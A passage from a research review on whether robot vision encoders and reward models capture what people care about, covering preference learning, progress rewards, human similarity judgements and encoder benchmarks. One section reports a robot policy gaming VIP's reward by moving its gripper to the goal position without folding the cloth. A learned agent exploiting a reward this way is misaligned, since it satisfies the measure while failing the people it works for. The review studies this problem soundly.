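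It would be easy to conclude that the other encoders lack the information needed to tell good behaviour from bad. The way RAPL works points to a different explanation. RAPL starts with ResNet-18, an image network trained on ImageNet's human labels, and replaces its last layer with a linear one that outputs 32 numbers. Only this layer changes during training. If *x* and *y* are the network's existing features for two images, and *W* is the table of weights in the new layer, the squared distance between the images is

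$$\lVert Wx - Wy \rVert^2 = (x-y)^{\top} W^{\top} W (x-y).$$

Training can therefore stretch some directions in the existing features and shrink others, but it can't create a feature that the frozen layers have discarded. RAPL and the ImageNet encoder share frozen layers, yet RAPL's correlation on the grouping task was 0.59 and the ImageNet encoder's was −0.09. Those layers must already have encoded much of what distinguished good behaviour from bad, and training on the rankings gave it more weight. Similarly, encoder C in the mug example encoded tilt but gave it little weight.

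The low correlations of R3M and MVP don't show that information is missing from them either. Nobody retrained their last layers on the same 150 rankings, so we don't know how much they would have improved. MVP's correlation rose slightly, from −0.10 to 0.19, after further training on unlabelled images of the task. Training on the video rankings helped much more, though it also adjusted a different network in a different way.

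The ImageNet encoder and R3M both had human input and still scored around zero, so the table also isn't a clean comparison between self-supervision and human input. ImageNet's labels identify the main object in a picture, and a label like "cup" doesn't indicate whether two blocks should move together. R3M's descriptions are closer to the task, but they mostly record what a person did. Human input seems to help when it addresses the distinction being tested.

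The biggest limitation is that these simulations replace the human with a formula that ranks videos consistently and without error. The researchers also judged the rewards against the same formula that produced the rankings. This is a good test of whether a method can recover a preference, but it can't show how closely distances follow the judgements of actual people.

### A real user and a real arm

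The 2024 version of the study partly fills this gap with three tasks on a real Franka arm. The user wanted the robot to pick up a cup by its handle without touching the inside, to hold a bag of chips by its edge without crushing them, and to take a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl. The existing policy usually completed the tasks, but often in ways the user disliked, so a measure of progress could do little to distinguish the attempts the user liked from the ones they didn't.

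The user ranked 20 sets of the robot's videos for each task. RAPL adjusted its encoder to fit these rankings, then automatically generated 200 more, which the researchers used to retrain the policy. For comparison, they trained other policies on rankings from the unadjusted distances, rankings from direct preference learning, and 100 rankings made by hand. The user then judged the robot's behaviour from 15 starting positions per task. The table shows the share the user approved.

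| Source of the rankings | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no retraining | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 rankings by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL, from 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct preference learning, from 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct preference learning, from 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| TCC | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| MVP | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| R3M | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

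On average, RAPL did as well as the hand-made rankings while using a fifth of the labels. This saves substantial time, since collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. The differences between the two on single tasks mean little, because each score comes from 15 trials and one trial changes it by 0.07.

The unadjusted distances did better here than we would expect from the simulations. TCC matched the hand-made rankings on the chips, and both TCC and MVP improved on the original policy for the cup. But the distances were unreliable, and R3M made the robot worse on two of the three tasks. With so few trials and one user's preferences per task, we can't tell whether the good scores came from something these encoders capture about careful handling or from a chance correlation with it.

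### Going through the motions

*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) tested VIP's reward on a real robot that had to improve by practice. The robot started with a policy that succeeded in 40 to 45% of trials, then practised for 100 episodes. Verghese and Atkeson's own method predicts how points on the relevant objects would move next in a human demonstration and rewards the robot for moving them in the same direction.

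| | Open microwave | Fold cloth | Wipe counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 45% | 45% | 40% |
| After practice with VIP's reward | 23% | 8% | 22% |
| After practice with the motion reward | 77% | 73% | 57% |

Practising with VIP's reward made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one run of the cloth task, the goal picture showed the gripper above the folded corners. The robot learned to skip the first corner, move its gripper straight to the final position and stop there. Matching the arm's position in the picture brought the robot closer to the goal in the representation, even though it hadn't folded anything. In a microwave episode, the robot missed the handle but still pulled back, and VIP's reward indicated some progress.

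Verghese and Atkeson also point out that pauses in successful videos distort distances trained on time, as they do the progress label used to probe π0.5. Their comparison somewhat favours their own method, which trains a separate model for each task, while VIP is a general model given only a goal picture. VIP also did about as well as the motion reward at opening a cabinet in simulation, where the robot had far more practice.

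The "human preferences" in the paper's title are the predicted movements of people in the videos, and nobody rated the robot's behaviour. *Event2Reward* (2026) uses "preference" differently, counting the video where the robot succeeds as the preferred one. Adding these comparisons to a progress reward barely changed the average score after learning across four simulated tasks, which was 19.4 with them and 19.6 without. This result is little evidence about human preferences, because the comparisons contained no human judgement beyond the definition of success.

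### Progress rewards and human evaluators

The best recent evidence on how well progress rewards match human judgments comes from *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), which argues that reward models need more examples of bad behaviour. It uses videos from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at different sites run several unidentified robot policies on the same task and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy tested three reward models and counted how often each agreed with the evaluator about which of two attempts was better.

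ReWiND, GVL and Dopamine all rely heavily on progress, but none of them measures distance in an embedding. ReWiND learns to output *t*/*T*, the elapsed share of the video, for expert demonstrations and 0 for artificially altered ones. GVL uses a general image-and-text model, here GPT-5, to score each frame. Dopamine is an image-and-text model trained further on automatically constructed progress labels.

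On picking and placing objects, the models agreed with evaluators on 72 to 77% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s (%) for turning objects and pouring, and to between 52 and 62% for using tools. A model's score for an attempt was the sum of its rewards over all frames, so differences in video length may account for some of the disagreement.

Two example videos suggest that the models can also overlook mistakes. In one, a robot has to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. It hits the bowl, but the rewards from all three models stay high. In the other, a robot spills some of the nuts it is pouring onto a plate, but the rewards from GVL and ReWiND keep rising. *CLIFT* (2026), which adapts a Google robot model to humanoid robots, likewise describes rewards from untrained image-and-text models as "miscalibrated toward surface progress".

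The usual test of such models wouldn't reveal the problem. It measures the rank correlation between a model's rewards and the order of the frames in expert videos. A reward based only on elapsed time would get a perfect score. A model that gives clean and messy pours the same reward could too, because the expert videos contain no messy pours.

Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failure before having it score new attempts. Written descriptions of typical failures hardly helped. Adding videos of real failures improved agreement by about 8% on the simpler tasks. On pouring and tool use, agreement improved by about 10%, but only when the examples also included a reward for each frame, chosen to fit the evaluators' preferences. Even with written descriptions of failures such as a dropped tool or a spill, GVL seems to have had trouble recognizing them in a video and lowering the reward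 accordingly.

One objection is that the cameras don't record everything that matters, such as how hard the gripper presses. Tian and colleagues reply that the human evaluators had no force or touch readings either, but could still tell which attempts were worse. The reply is convincing for a toppled bowl or spilled nuts, because both are visible in the video.

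## Do self-supervised models judge similarity as people do?

Human ratings of robot behaviour are scarce, but psychologists have collected millions of judgements from thousands of people about which photographs of objects are alike. We can compare a model's distances with these judgements instead of with a formula. DINOv2, the best-scoring self-supervised model in the two main comparisons, matches a person's judgement 51% of the time. Guessing would score 33%, and the best possible score is about 67%. A linear transformation learned from human judgements raises DINOv2's score to 60.5%. But these figures come from photographs of different objects, and a robot has to distinguish good and bad ways of handling the same object.

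### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three photographs and picks the one least like the other two. Hebart and colleagues used it with THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Their first dataset has 1.46 million answers from 5,301 online workers, and a later one has 4.7 million from 12,340. Nobody gives a numerical rating, so differences in how people use a rating scale don't affect the answers.

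A model answers from its embedding. For each pair of photographs, researchers compute the cosine similarity of the two representations,

$$S_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert \, \lVert x_j \rVert}.$$

The two photographs with the highest similarity count as the most alike, and the third is the model's odd one out. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, one for redness and one for how much an object looks like tableware. It gives a red mug (2, 1), a white bowl (0, 1) and a tomato (2, 0). The similarity is 0.45 for mug and bowl, 0.89 for mug and tomato, and 0 for bowl and tomato. The encoder therefore picks the bowl as the odd one out, while most people would probably pick the tomato.

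Each triplet has three possible answers, so guessing is right 33.3% of the time. The best possible score is well below 100% because people disagree. Nearly everyone picks the candelabra from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but a knife, a table and a candelabra have no obvious odd one out. Hebart and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and estimated that no model could match more than 67.2% of individual answers. A score of 50% is therefore about halfway between guessing and the best possible score.

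### Comparing whole tables of similarities

Other datasets record a similarity for every pair of pictures. In the multi-arrangement task, for example, people move pictures around a screen until the distances between them reflect how alike they are. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the resulting table with the model's. Here are two such tables for the mug, bowl and tomato, in that order, with invented values for the person:

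$$S_{\text{person}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad S_{\text{model}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.45 & 0.89 \\ 0.45 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.89 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each table is symmetric, so only the three values above the diagonal count. From most to least alike, the person ranks the pairs mug–bowl, mug–tomato, bowl–tomato. The model swaps the first two. If *d* is the difference in rank for each of the *n* pairs, Spearman's rank correlation is

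$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\,(1+1+0)}{3 \times 8} = 0.5.$$

With only three pairs, half of all possible rankings would score 0.5 or more, so this result means very little. One commonly used dataset has 118 photographs, which give 6,903 pairs.

Both tests measure whether an encoder weights features as people do. If we multiply the encoder's tableware number by four, the similarity between mug and bowl rises to 0.89 and the similarity between mug and tomato falls to 0.45. The encoder now picks the tomato, and the rank correlation is 1. A linear transformation can rescale every direction of a representation at once. As with RAPL's last layer, if the transformation improves agreement on new objects, the representation must already have encoded the necessary features.

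### Objective, data and size

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, gave the odd-one-out task to dozens of image models. They learned a linear transformation for each model from about 433,000 human answers and tested it on objects that those answers did not cover. The first seven rows of the table are for the same network, ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet photographs.

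| Training | Agreement with people | After linear transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Solve jigsaws of the image (Jigsaw) | 39.6% | 50.1% |
| Detect how far the image is rotated (RotNet) | 39.8% | 50.8% |
| Match altered copies only (SwAV) | 42.3% | 51.8% |
| Match altered copies only (Barlow Twins) | 42.4% | 50.5% |
| Match copies, separate other images (SimCLR) | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| Match copies, separate other images (MoCo-v2) | 47.9% | 55.9% |
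| Human category labels | 51.0% | 56.1% |
| Image–text pairs (CLIP, large version) | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| Labels for about 3 billion images (ViT-G) | 53.9% | 61.2% |

The choice of self-supervised objective changed agreement with people's similarity judgments by up to eight percentage points. Barlow Twins and SwAV recognise ImageNet categories better than SimCLR and MoCo-v2 do, but they agree less with people. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute this to the fact that only SimCLR and MoCo-v2 learn by contrasting each image with others.

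Training with category labels gave ResNet-50 a lead of almost four points over SimCLR, but the lead disappeared after the transformation. The labels seem to have changed the weights more than they changed what the network encoded. The comparison also favours labels, because ImageNet's labels and the THINGS categories are both names of objects. Even so, label smoothing, a small change to the labelled training, reduced agreement to 45.8%, below SimCLR's.

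CLIP shows the reverse pattern. Its raw distances agreed with people no better than SimCLR's, but after the transformation it was four points ahead. Training on text probably helped it encode more of what people use to judge similarity, although CLIP was also trained on hundreds of times more pictures.

Agreement had no visible relation to the number of parameters and a correlation of only 0.10 with accuracy at recognising ImageNet categories. That correlation rose to 0.70 in a similar task with answers taken from category labels instead of people, so the three-picture format doesn't explain the weak result. More data helped up to a point, but models trained on 400 million to 6.6 billion image–text pairs all reached between 60 and 61.5% after the transformation, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that larger datasets alone would close the gap.

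### Broad and fine distinctions

An average score on THINGS can hide which distinctions a model gets wrong. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues therefore collected odd-one-out answers from 473 people for three kinds of triplet. Triplets testing broad distinctions had pictures from three different categories, those testing fine distinctions had three pictures from one category, and those testing category boundaries had two pictures from one category and one from another. All the models in the table have the same transformer architecture.

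| | Broad | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person against the majority of the others | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |
| DINOv1, self-supervised on ImageNet | 52.4% | 62.9% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2, self-supervised on a larger collection | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet labels | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| CapPa, trained to write captions | 43.0% | 49.4% | 70.4% |
| SigLIP, trained on image–text pairs | 46.9% | 53.4% | 82.0% |

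Here the self-supervised models agreed with people better than the models trained on labels or captions did. DINOv1 and ViT-B learned from the same photographs, so their 16-point gap on broad distinctions is the cleanest comparison in the table.

The other labelled networks in the 2022 comparison help reconcile this result with the earlier lead of labels over SimCLR. Transformers trained on ImageNet labels also did badly, at about 37 to 42%. Whether training uses labels evidently matters less than how it arranges the categories. A classifier has to separate dogs from fish, but its loss doesn't require dogs to be nearer to fish than to chairs. In the labelled transformer, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background.

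A linear map may still be able to recover the relations between categories. After a linear transformation based on the THINGS answers, SigLIP's agreement on broad distinctions rose from 46.9% to 68.2% and DINOv2's from 57.4% to 66.1%. ViT-B reached only 41.0%. DINOv2's advantage over SigLIP therefore came from how it weighted its features, and SigLIP, which was trained with text, encoded these relations at least as well.

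Muttenthaler and colleagues then used human answers to change the models. They adjusted a large SigLIP model to fit the THINGS answers, used it to generate answers for ten million new triplets of ImageNet photographs, and trained the other models to give similar answers. DINOv2's agreement on broad distinctions rose to 68.6%. When they instead trained DINOv2 on answers from the unadjusted SigLIP model, its agreement fell to 49.4%, so the gain depended on the human answers.

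The model's score of 68.6% is higher than the 61.9% for people, but the two scores are measured against different majorities. The human score is how often one person agrees with the majority of four others, while the model's score is how often it agrees with the majority of all five. A model that has learned typical answers can also match a majority more often than one person with individual quirks, so the higher score doesn't show that the model captures human similarity judgments better than people do.

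Fine distinctions are the most relevant to a robot's task, because an upright mug and a tipped one are both mugs. DINOv1 scored within three percentage points of the human figure on these distinctions without any human input. Adjusting it with the linear transformation learned from the THINGS answers, which mostly concern broad distinctions, lowered its score from 62.9 to 60.9%. The same adjustment lowered the score of a small transformer trained with labels from 51.3 to 43.4%. An encoder that learns to represent mugs and bowls as similar could become less sensitive to tilt. Nobody has tested tilt in this way, and people who compare three mugs may be judging by colour or shape instead.

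### The same answer for different reasons

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, asked which properties of the objects explain the odd-one-out choices. They scored each object on a small number of dimensions and adjusted the scores until the scores predicted the choices. They did this separately for the 4.7 million human answers and for 20 million answers from VGG-16, an older network trained on ImageNet labels. This produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

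Two experts then looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension, without knowing whether the dimension came from people or a network. They rated most human dimensions as semantic, meaning they concern what a thing is or what it is for, such as "food-related". The network had many more visual dimensions, such as "round" or "green", and more that mixed the two. Four other networks, including the self-supervised Barlow Twins, showed the same tendency. The tendency was weaker in CLIP.

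RSA found a correlation of 0.55 between people's similarities and VGG-16's, but even dimensions that seemed to match could differ in what they picked out. On one animal dimension, the network gave very low scores to some animals and high scores to cages and wire mesh. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In many triplets, people and the network picked the same photograph but relied on different dimensions.

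This limits what we can infer from a high agreement score. A model that groups objects by appearance will often agree with people, because things of the same kind tend to look alike. Its judgments differ from people's when a small visual difference matters a lot, as with a clear puddle on a pale floor. If robot encoders share this emphasis on appearance, they may represent the wet floor almost identically to the dry one, even if they do well on THINGS.

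### From photographs to video

DINOv2 is the newest self-supervised image model in these odd-one-out tests. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) examines its successor, DINOv3, but compares it with brain activity instead of similarity judgements. The study includes versions of DINOv3 trained only on satellite images or only on pictures of cells, to separate the effect of the training images from the effect of the training method.

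For video encoders of the kind robots use, researchers have begun to collect people's judgements of whole clips. *Generative Uncertainty as a Self-supervised Signal for Semantic Similarity Learning* (2026) tests V-JEPA 2.1 and VideoMAEv2 on ConViS-Bench, where people rate how similar two videos are in their main action, subjects, objects, location and order of actions. A video of a person carrying a mug through a kitchen and one of a person carrying a mug through an office would score high on action and low on location, so a single distance between the videos can't match both ratings. The distances agreed better with people's ratings when learned masks selected only some of the encoders' features. The gains remained even when the mask removed a large share of V-JEPA's features. This suggests that the encoder captures much of what people compare but mixes it with features that distort the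 distances.

*Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) tests whether learning to predict video is enough for a model to judge the similarity of social scenes as people do. It compares V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 with human similarity judgements and adds training on such judgements. It also cites earlier work in which embeddings of written captions often matched human similarity judgements better than vision encoders did.

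These benchmarks are closer to robotics than photographs of objects are, but they still test judgments of how alike two videos are. People would rate videos of a careful pour and one that spills a little as very similar, even if they strongly preferred the careful one. Triplets of robot behaviour ranked by preference, as in RAPL, are a more direct measure of what people care about.

### What people represent depends on what they are doing

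All these tests also assume that there is one human representation to match. The 2023 survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment* describes one study that combined many people's odd-one-out answers into those of a single representative participant. Mahner and colleagues told some participants to focus on the object and others to focus on the whole image, and found no detectable difference in their answers. But neither instruction gave people a goal for using the objects, and a goal can greatly change what people represent.

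Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, studied this with mazes. Participants moved a dot to a goal past seven obstacles, all of them visible. The theory was that people plan with a simplified version of the maze, which includes an obstacle only if doing so is worth the mental effort. A simplified version *c* has the value

$$\text{value}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|,$$

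where $\pi_c$ is the best plan for the simplified maze, *U* is how well that plan works in the real one, and |*c*| is the number of obstacles included. Each step costs one point. If thinking about an obstacle saves six steps, including it is worth 6 − 1 = 5 points. If the obstacle is nowhere near any sensible route, including it saves nothing and costs a point, so people should leave it out.

The researchers couldn't observe these representations directly, so they measured them in several ways. In one experiment, 161 people solved 12 mazes and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. In another, people saw two possible obstacles after finishing a maze and had to say which had been there. People were more aware of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should include in their representations, and they remembered those obstacles better.

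The second experiment tested whether people simply remember whatever is close to their path. It used mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still affected the choice, because a different route would have been shorter without them. One additional group looked at the same patterns without planning, and another followed a trail of crumbs along someone else's route. After Ho and colleagues accounted for these two groups' answers, the theory still helped explain what the planners remembered.

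They also measured planning as it happened, by hiding each obstacle until people hovered over it with the mouse. People were more likely to uncover the relevant obstacles and looked at them for longer. Across nine measures, removing the theory's prediction from a statistical model that also included ten alternative explanations always caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit.

People may build such representations piece by piece. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that simulates a few steps, looks where the simulation is heading, and adds an object to its representation only when that object is about to become relevant. The model makes good predictions even though it encodes few objects.

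These results support giving a robot an encoder that keeps many features and a separate step that weights them for the current task. An encoder that permanently dropped every obstacle a person ignores on one route would fail on later routes where those obstacles matter.

We can't learn everything a robot should represent from the maze results, either, because people may consider more when they judge a result than they represent when they plan the task. Only the number of steps counted in the maze, so nothing off the route could matter. In a kitchen, someone planning how to put the pans away may not think of the sleeping cat, but will still mind when the noise wakes it.

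### Where people and game-playing agents look

Gaze is another measure of what people attend to during a task. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared human gaze with the attention of agents trained to play six Atari games. These agents learned from the game's score rather than through self-supervision.

To find out what an agent attends to, the researchers blurred one small part of the screen at a time and measured how much the network's last internal representation changed. If blurring the ball changes the representation a lot, the ball matters to the agent's choice of action. This is better evidence of what the agent uses than a linear probe gives, though the agent never saw blurred screens in training.

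The researchers recorded the gaze of expert human players, who played slowly enough to look carefully. Agents often get into positions that experts never reach, so the researchers trained a network on the recordings to predict where an expert would look. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with real gaze, so the comparison uses only an approximation of where people look.

The agents' attention had a correlation of 0.17 with the predicted human gaze before training and 0.32 afterwards. Untrained agents therefore had more than half of the final correlation, probably because untrained networks respond to conspicuous parts of an image. Agents trained from different random starting points had a correlation of 0.92 with one another, so chance differences in training can't explain the gap between agents and people. Some of the gap may come from using gaze as the measure, since people can keep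 something in mind without looking at it.

The agents' attention also depended on how far ahead they had to plan. It was most like people's when each step into the future reduced a reward's value by 10%. When future rewards counted almost fully, the agents playing Breakout attended mainly to the number of lives left, while people watched the ball.

Guo and colleagues then looked at the moments just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' attention was less like people's than usual, and in one example the agent ignored an enemy that a person would have watched. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agents' attention was more like people's than usual. The agent attended to the approaching ghost but still ran into it.

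## Does a representation that controls a robot better also match people better?

The Ms. Pac-Man agent attended to the ghost much as a person would and still ran into it. Conversely, a robot can do its task well with a representation that ignores what people care about. Researchers usually compare robot encoders by success rate, which records whether the robot delivered a mug, for example, but not how it carried it.

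Suppose a policy built on encoder X delivers the mug in 90% of trials and spills coffee in 40%, while a policy built on encoder Y delivers the mug in 85% and spills coffee in 5%. X has the higher success rate, but a person who gives one point for a delivery and takes off half a point for a spill would prefer Y, which averages 0.85 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.825 points per trial, compared with 0.90 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.70 for X.

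Choosing encoders by task success neither favours nor penalises those that ignore tilt, unless tilt affects the score, for instance because a tipped mug is harder to set down. How closely usefulness for control goes with agreement with people therefore depends on how many features affect both. Similarly, the progress reward kept rising while a robot crossed a forbidden zone because crossing it didn't reduce measured progress.

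### What predicts a robot's success

Early benchmarks looked for one encoder that would suit every robot. Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex*, compared encoders on 17 tasks, from turning a pen in a robotic hand to finding a chair in an unfamiliar building, and found that none was best on all of them. R3M scored highest on three of the seven groups of tasks, with 96% success at tabletop manipulation, but found named objects in buildings in only 23% of trials, compared with 57% for CLIP. The team's own encoder, VC-1, learned to fill in hidden parts of images taken mostly from first-person video. It beat the best earlier encoder by 1.2% on average but did worse than others on some tasks.

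The best encoder also depends on how the robot uses it. *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 14 encoders on 21 simulated tasks. R3M did best with behaviour cloning, in which a small policy network learns to copy demonstrated actions. When the reward was based on distance in the representation, R3M came second to last, with about 25% success. MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, almost never succeeded with that reward.

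Different measurements predicted success for behaviour cloning and for distance rewards. Behaviour cloning in a simulated kitchen worked better when a linear probe could more accurately recover things like object locations and joint positions from the representation (the correlation between probe error and success was −0.78). Distance rewards worked better when an image's nearest neighbours in the representation more accurately predicted its ImageNet category (a correlation of 0.91). The first measurement shows whether features are encoded, while the second also depends on how they are weighted. Hu and colleagues compared the distance rewards with reward formulas that they describe as capturing human intuition about the task, but nobody rated the robot's behaviour.

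In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) compared robot performance with shape bias, a trait that people have. They trained policies on 15 encoders and then changed the lighting and textures or added distracting objects. They measured each encoder's shape bias using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly go by the shape. Among transformers, shape bias had little relation to success in the changed scenes, which surprised Burns and colleagues. How closely the network's attention followed the outlines of objects predicted success better. Shape bias looked more promising as a predictor among ResNets, but they could test only a few.

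In *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) retested both predictors and added a broader one. They trained linear readouts on nine encoders to recover the simulator's record of each scene, including the position, orientation, size and material of objects, the lighting and the robot's pose. The table shows how each measure correlated with the success of policies trained on the same encoders.

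| Measure | MetaWorld | RoboCasa | SimplerEnv, Google robot | SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering the full scene record | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Segmenting objects | −0.27 | 0.53 | −0.48 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Shape bias | −0.91 | −0.29 | 0.63 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.59 | 0.24 | −0.66 | −0.25 | −0.02 |

With nine encoders, a correlation of 0.63 is compatible with no relation. The correlation between shape bias and success also changes sign between settings, so shape bias is at best an unreliable predictor. How well the scene record could be recovered from a representation predicted success in every setting, and it predicted success about as well for five encoders on a real robot arm.

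This is the best sign from robotics that useful encoders tend to encode things people care about, such as a mug's tilt, which is part of its orientation. The scene record also shows that what helps a robot can differ from what people care about. An object's material, taken alone, was the worst predictor of success in two of the four settings. People would want a robot to distinguish a glass from a plastic cup, but these tasks hardly seem to have depended on it.

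A distinction that people make easily can also help a robot. In *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested 14 encoders on ten tasks. When a gripper goes down to a box and comes up again, the images differ by only a few pixels, so the encoders represent the two stages almost identically. But the robot has to act differently in each, and a person would call one "reaching" and the other "lifting". Adding a code for the time step, which distinguishes the two stages, raised success for most encoders, and by 16.4% in a task where the robot picks an object from a bin.

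Tsagkas and colleagues also trained a module to pick out the relevant parts of the image. In familiar scenes it raised average success only from 63.1% to 66.4%, but under changed lighting and textures it tripled success on some tasks. A policy can thus rely on a spurious feature, such as the look of the tabletop, and still score almost as well in familiar scenes.

### The largest recent comparison

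*HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 encoders on 24 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, using the same policy design for each encoder. Twelve tasks came from RoboCasa, where a humanoid works in a kitchen, and twelve from RoboTwin, where two arms work at a cluttered table. The encoders' rankings on the two sets agreed only moderately (correlation of 0.43).

On RoboTwin, the best predictor of success was how accurately a small network could recover the commanded movement from two frames. The network's error had a correlation of −0.75 with success there, but only −0.47 on RoboCasa. The five encoders with the lowest error on RoboTwin included one within half a point of the best. On RoboCasa, choosing five encoders this way did worse than choosing at random. Yeom and colleagues likewise found that being able to recover actions from a representation doesn't guarantee a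 better policy.

Scores on standard vision tests did not predict how well a representation controlled a robot. DINOv3 segments images better than DINOv2 at every matched size, but policies using it succeeded 19 to 22 percentage points less often on RoboTwin.

Liang and colleagues also trained five of the encoders further together with the policy. Success rates on RoboTwin rose for all five, in one case from 50% to 76%. The robot's movement and pose became easier to read from all five encoders, but object positions became harder to read from four. Training for success can therefore make a representation worse at encoding where objects are, which a person watching the robot would care about. The probe for object positions covered only four tasks, so this result may not hold more widely.

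When the researchers averaged DINOv2's representation over all positions in the image, its success rate on RoboCasa fell from 32% to 10%. The similarity tests in the previous section may therefore miss much of what a robot policy uses when comparing models with people, because the odd-one-out task uses a single list of numbers for each photograph.

None of these teams reports asking people to judge how well the robot did a task or which scenes look alike. We can still compare some of their results with the similarity tests. In those tests, DINOv2 matched people's judgments on 57% of broad distinctions, SigLIP on 47%, and a transformer trained on category labels on 36%. In *HIVE-Bench*, policies built on models of the same three kinds succeeded in 49%, 28% and 19% of RoboTwin trials, respectively. The order is the same, but that would happen by chance one time in six, and the two teams may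 have used different versions of the models.

### Agreement with people and other vision tasks

Outside robotics, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They then tested how well the same models learned new categories from 1 to 80 examples and recognised unusual pictures. The table shows the share of unusual pictures recognised by models with different levels of agreement with people, averaged over five models at each level.

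| Pictures | Highest agreement | Nearest the average | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most models | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The models that agreed most with people did best, but those that agreed least beat those with middling agreement. Performance at learning from few examples followed the same U-shape.

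Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this from the noisy-channel argument described earlier. If a model's answers match a person's 90% of the time, each answer carries 0.53 bits of information. Answers that match only 10% of the time carry just as much, because the learner can reverse them all. At 50%, they carry none. The data support the predicted shape better than they support the explanation, because the theory puts the low point at 50% agreement, while the experiment measured distance from the average model.

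The groups of five also make the effect look stronger than it is. Across all 491 models, after the researchers corrected for ImageNet accuracy, distance from average agreement correlated only 0.17 to 0.24 with accuracy on the unusual pictures. It predicted about a fifth of the variation in learning from one example, and less when the new pictures were handwritten digits instead of objects. Models in the BEiT family agreed very little with people but still learned well from few examples.

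A stronger test is to change how well a model agrees with people and see what else changes. *DreamSim* fine-tunes vision models on human judgements of image similarity. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), Sundaram and colleagues found in 2024 that models adjusted this way were better at counting objects, finding a particular object in other pictures and segmenting images. Being better at finding a particular object would help a robot that has to pick out one mug among several. But nobody has shown that this gain carries over to a robot policy, and how well a model segmented images predicted success in only some of the robot benchmarks.

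The same paper describes simple transformations that raise agreement with people's judgements but worsen performance on other tasks. A method called gLocal avoids this by matching people's judgements on the overall arrangement of images while preserving which images are close neighbours.

A model's agreement with people at one level of detail may be a poor predictor of its agreement at another. After Muttenthaler and colleagues tuned models on judgements about whole objects, the models' agreement with people about small image patches hardly changed. Similarly, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports that people found a model's features easier to interpret when the model agreed with them more on broad similarity, but found no reliable relation between interpretability and agreement on fine similarity. The reported significance levels imply that only about six models were tested, so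 a moderate relation could have gone unnoticed. A robot that must treat two mugs differently because one is tilted needs the fine distinctions.

In one related intervention in robotics, Huo, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned R3M and two other encoders on skills that people use when handling things, such as detecting hands and recognising the state of an object (*Human-oriented Representation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*). All three encoders then worked better for robot manipulation. People chose the skills and the researchers measured the robot's performance, so the result is evidence that human-chosen features are useful, but it doesn't show whether the encoders came to agree with people's judgements.

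### Higher reward, less natural movement

The clearest case in which people judged controllers with known task scores comes from a simulated humanoid. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, compared TD3, which trains a new controller for each task from its reward, with one general controller that never trains on the tasks. The general controller learns an embedding *B*(*s*) for each state of the body. Given examples of states and their rewards, it computes

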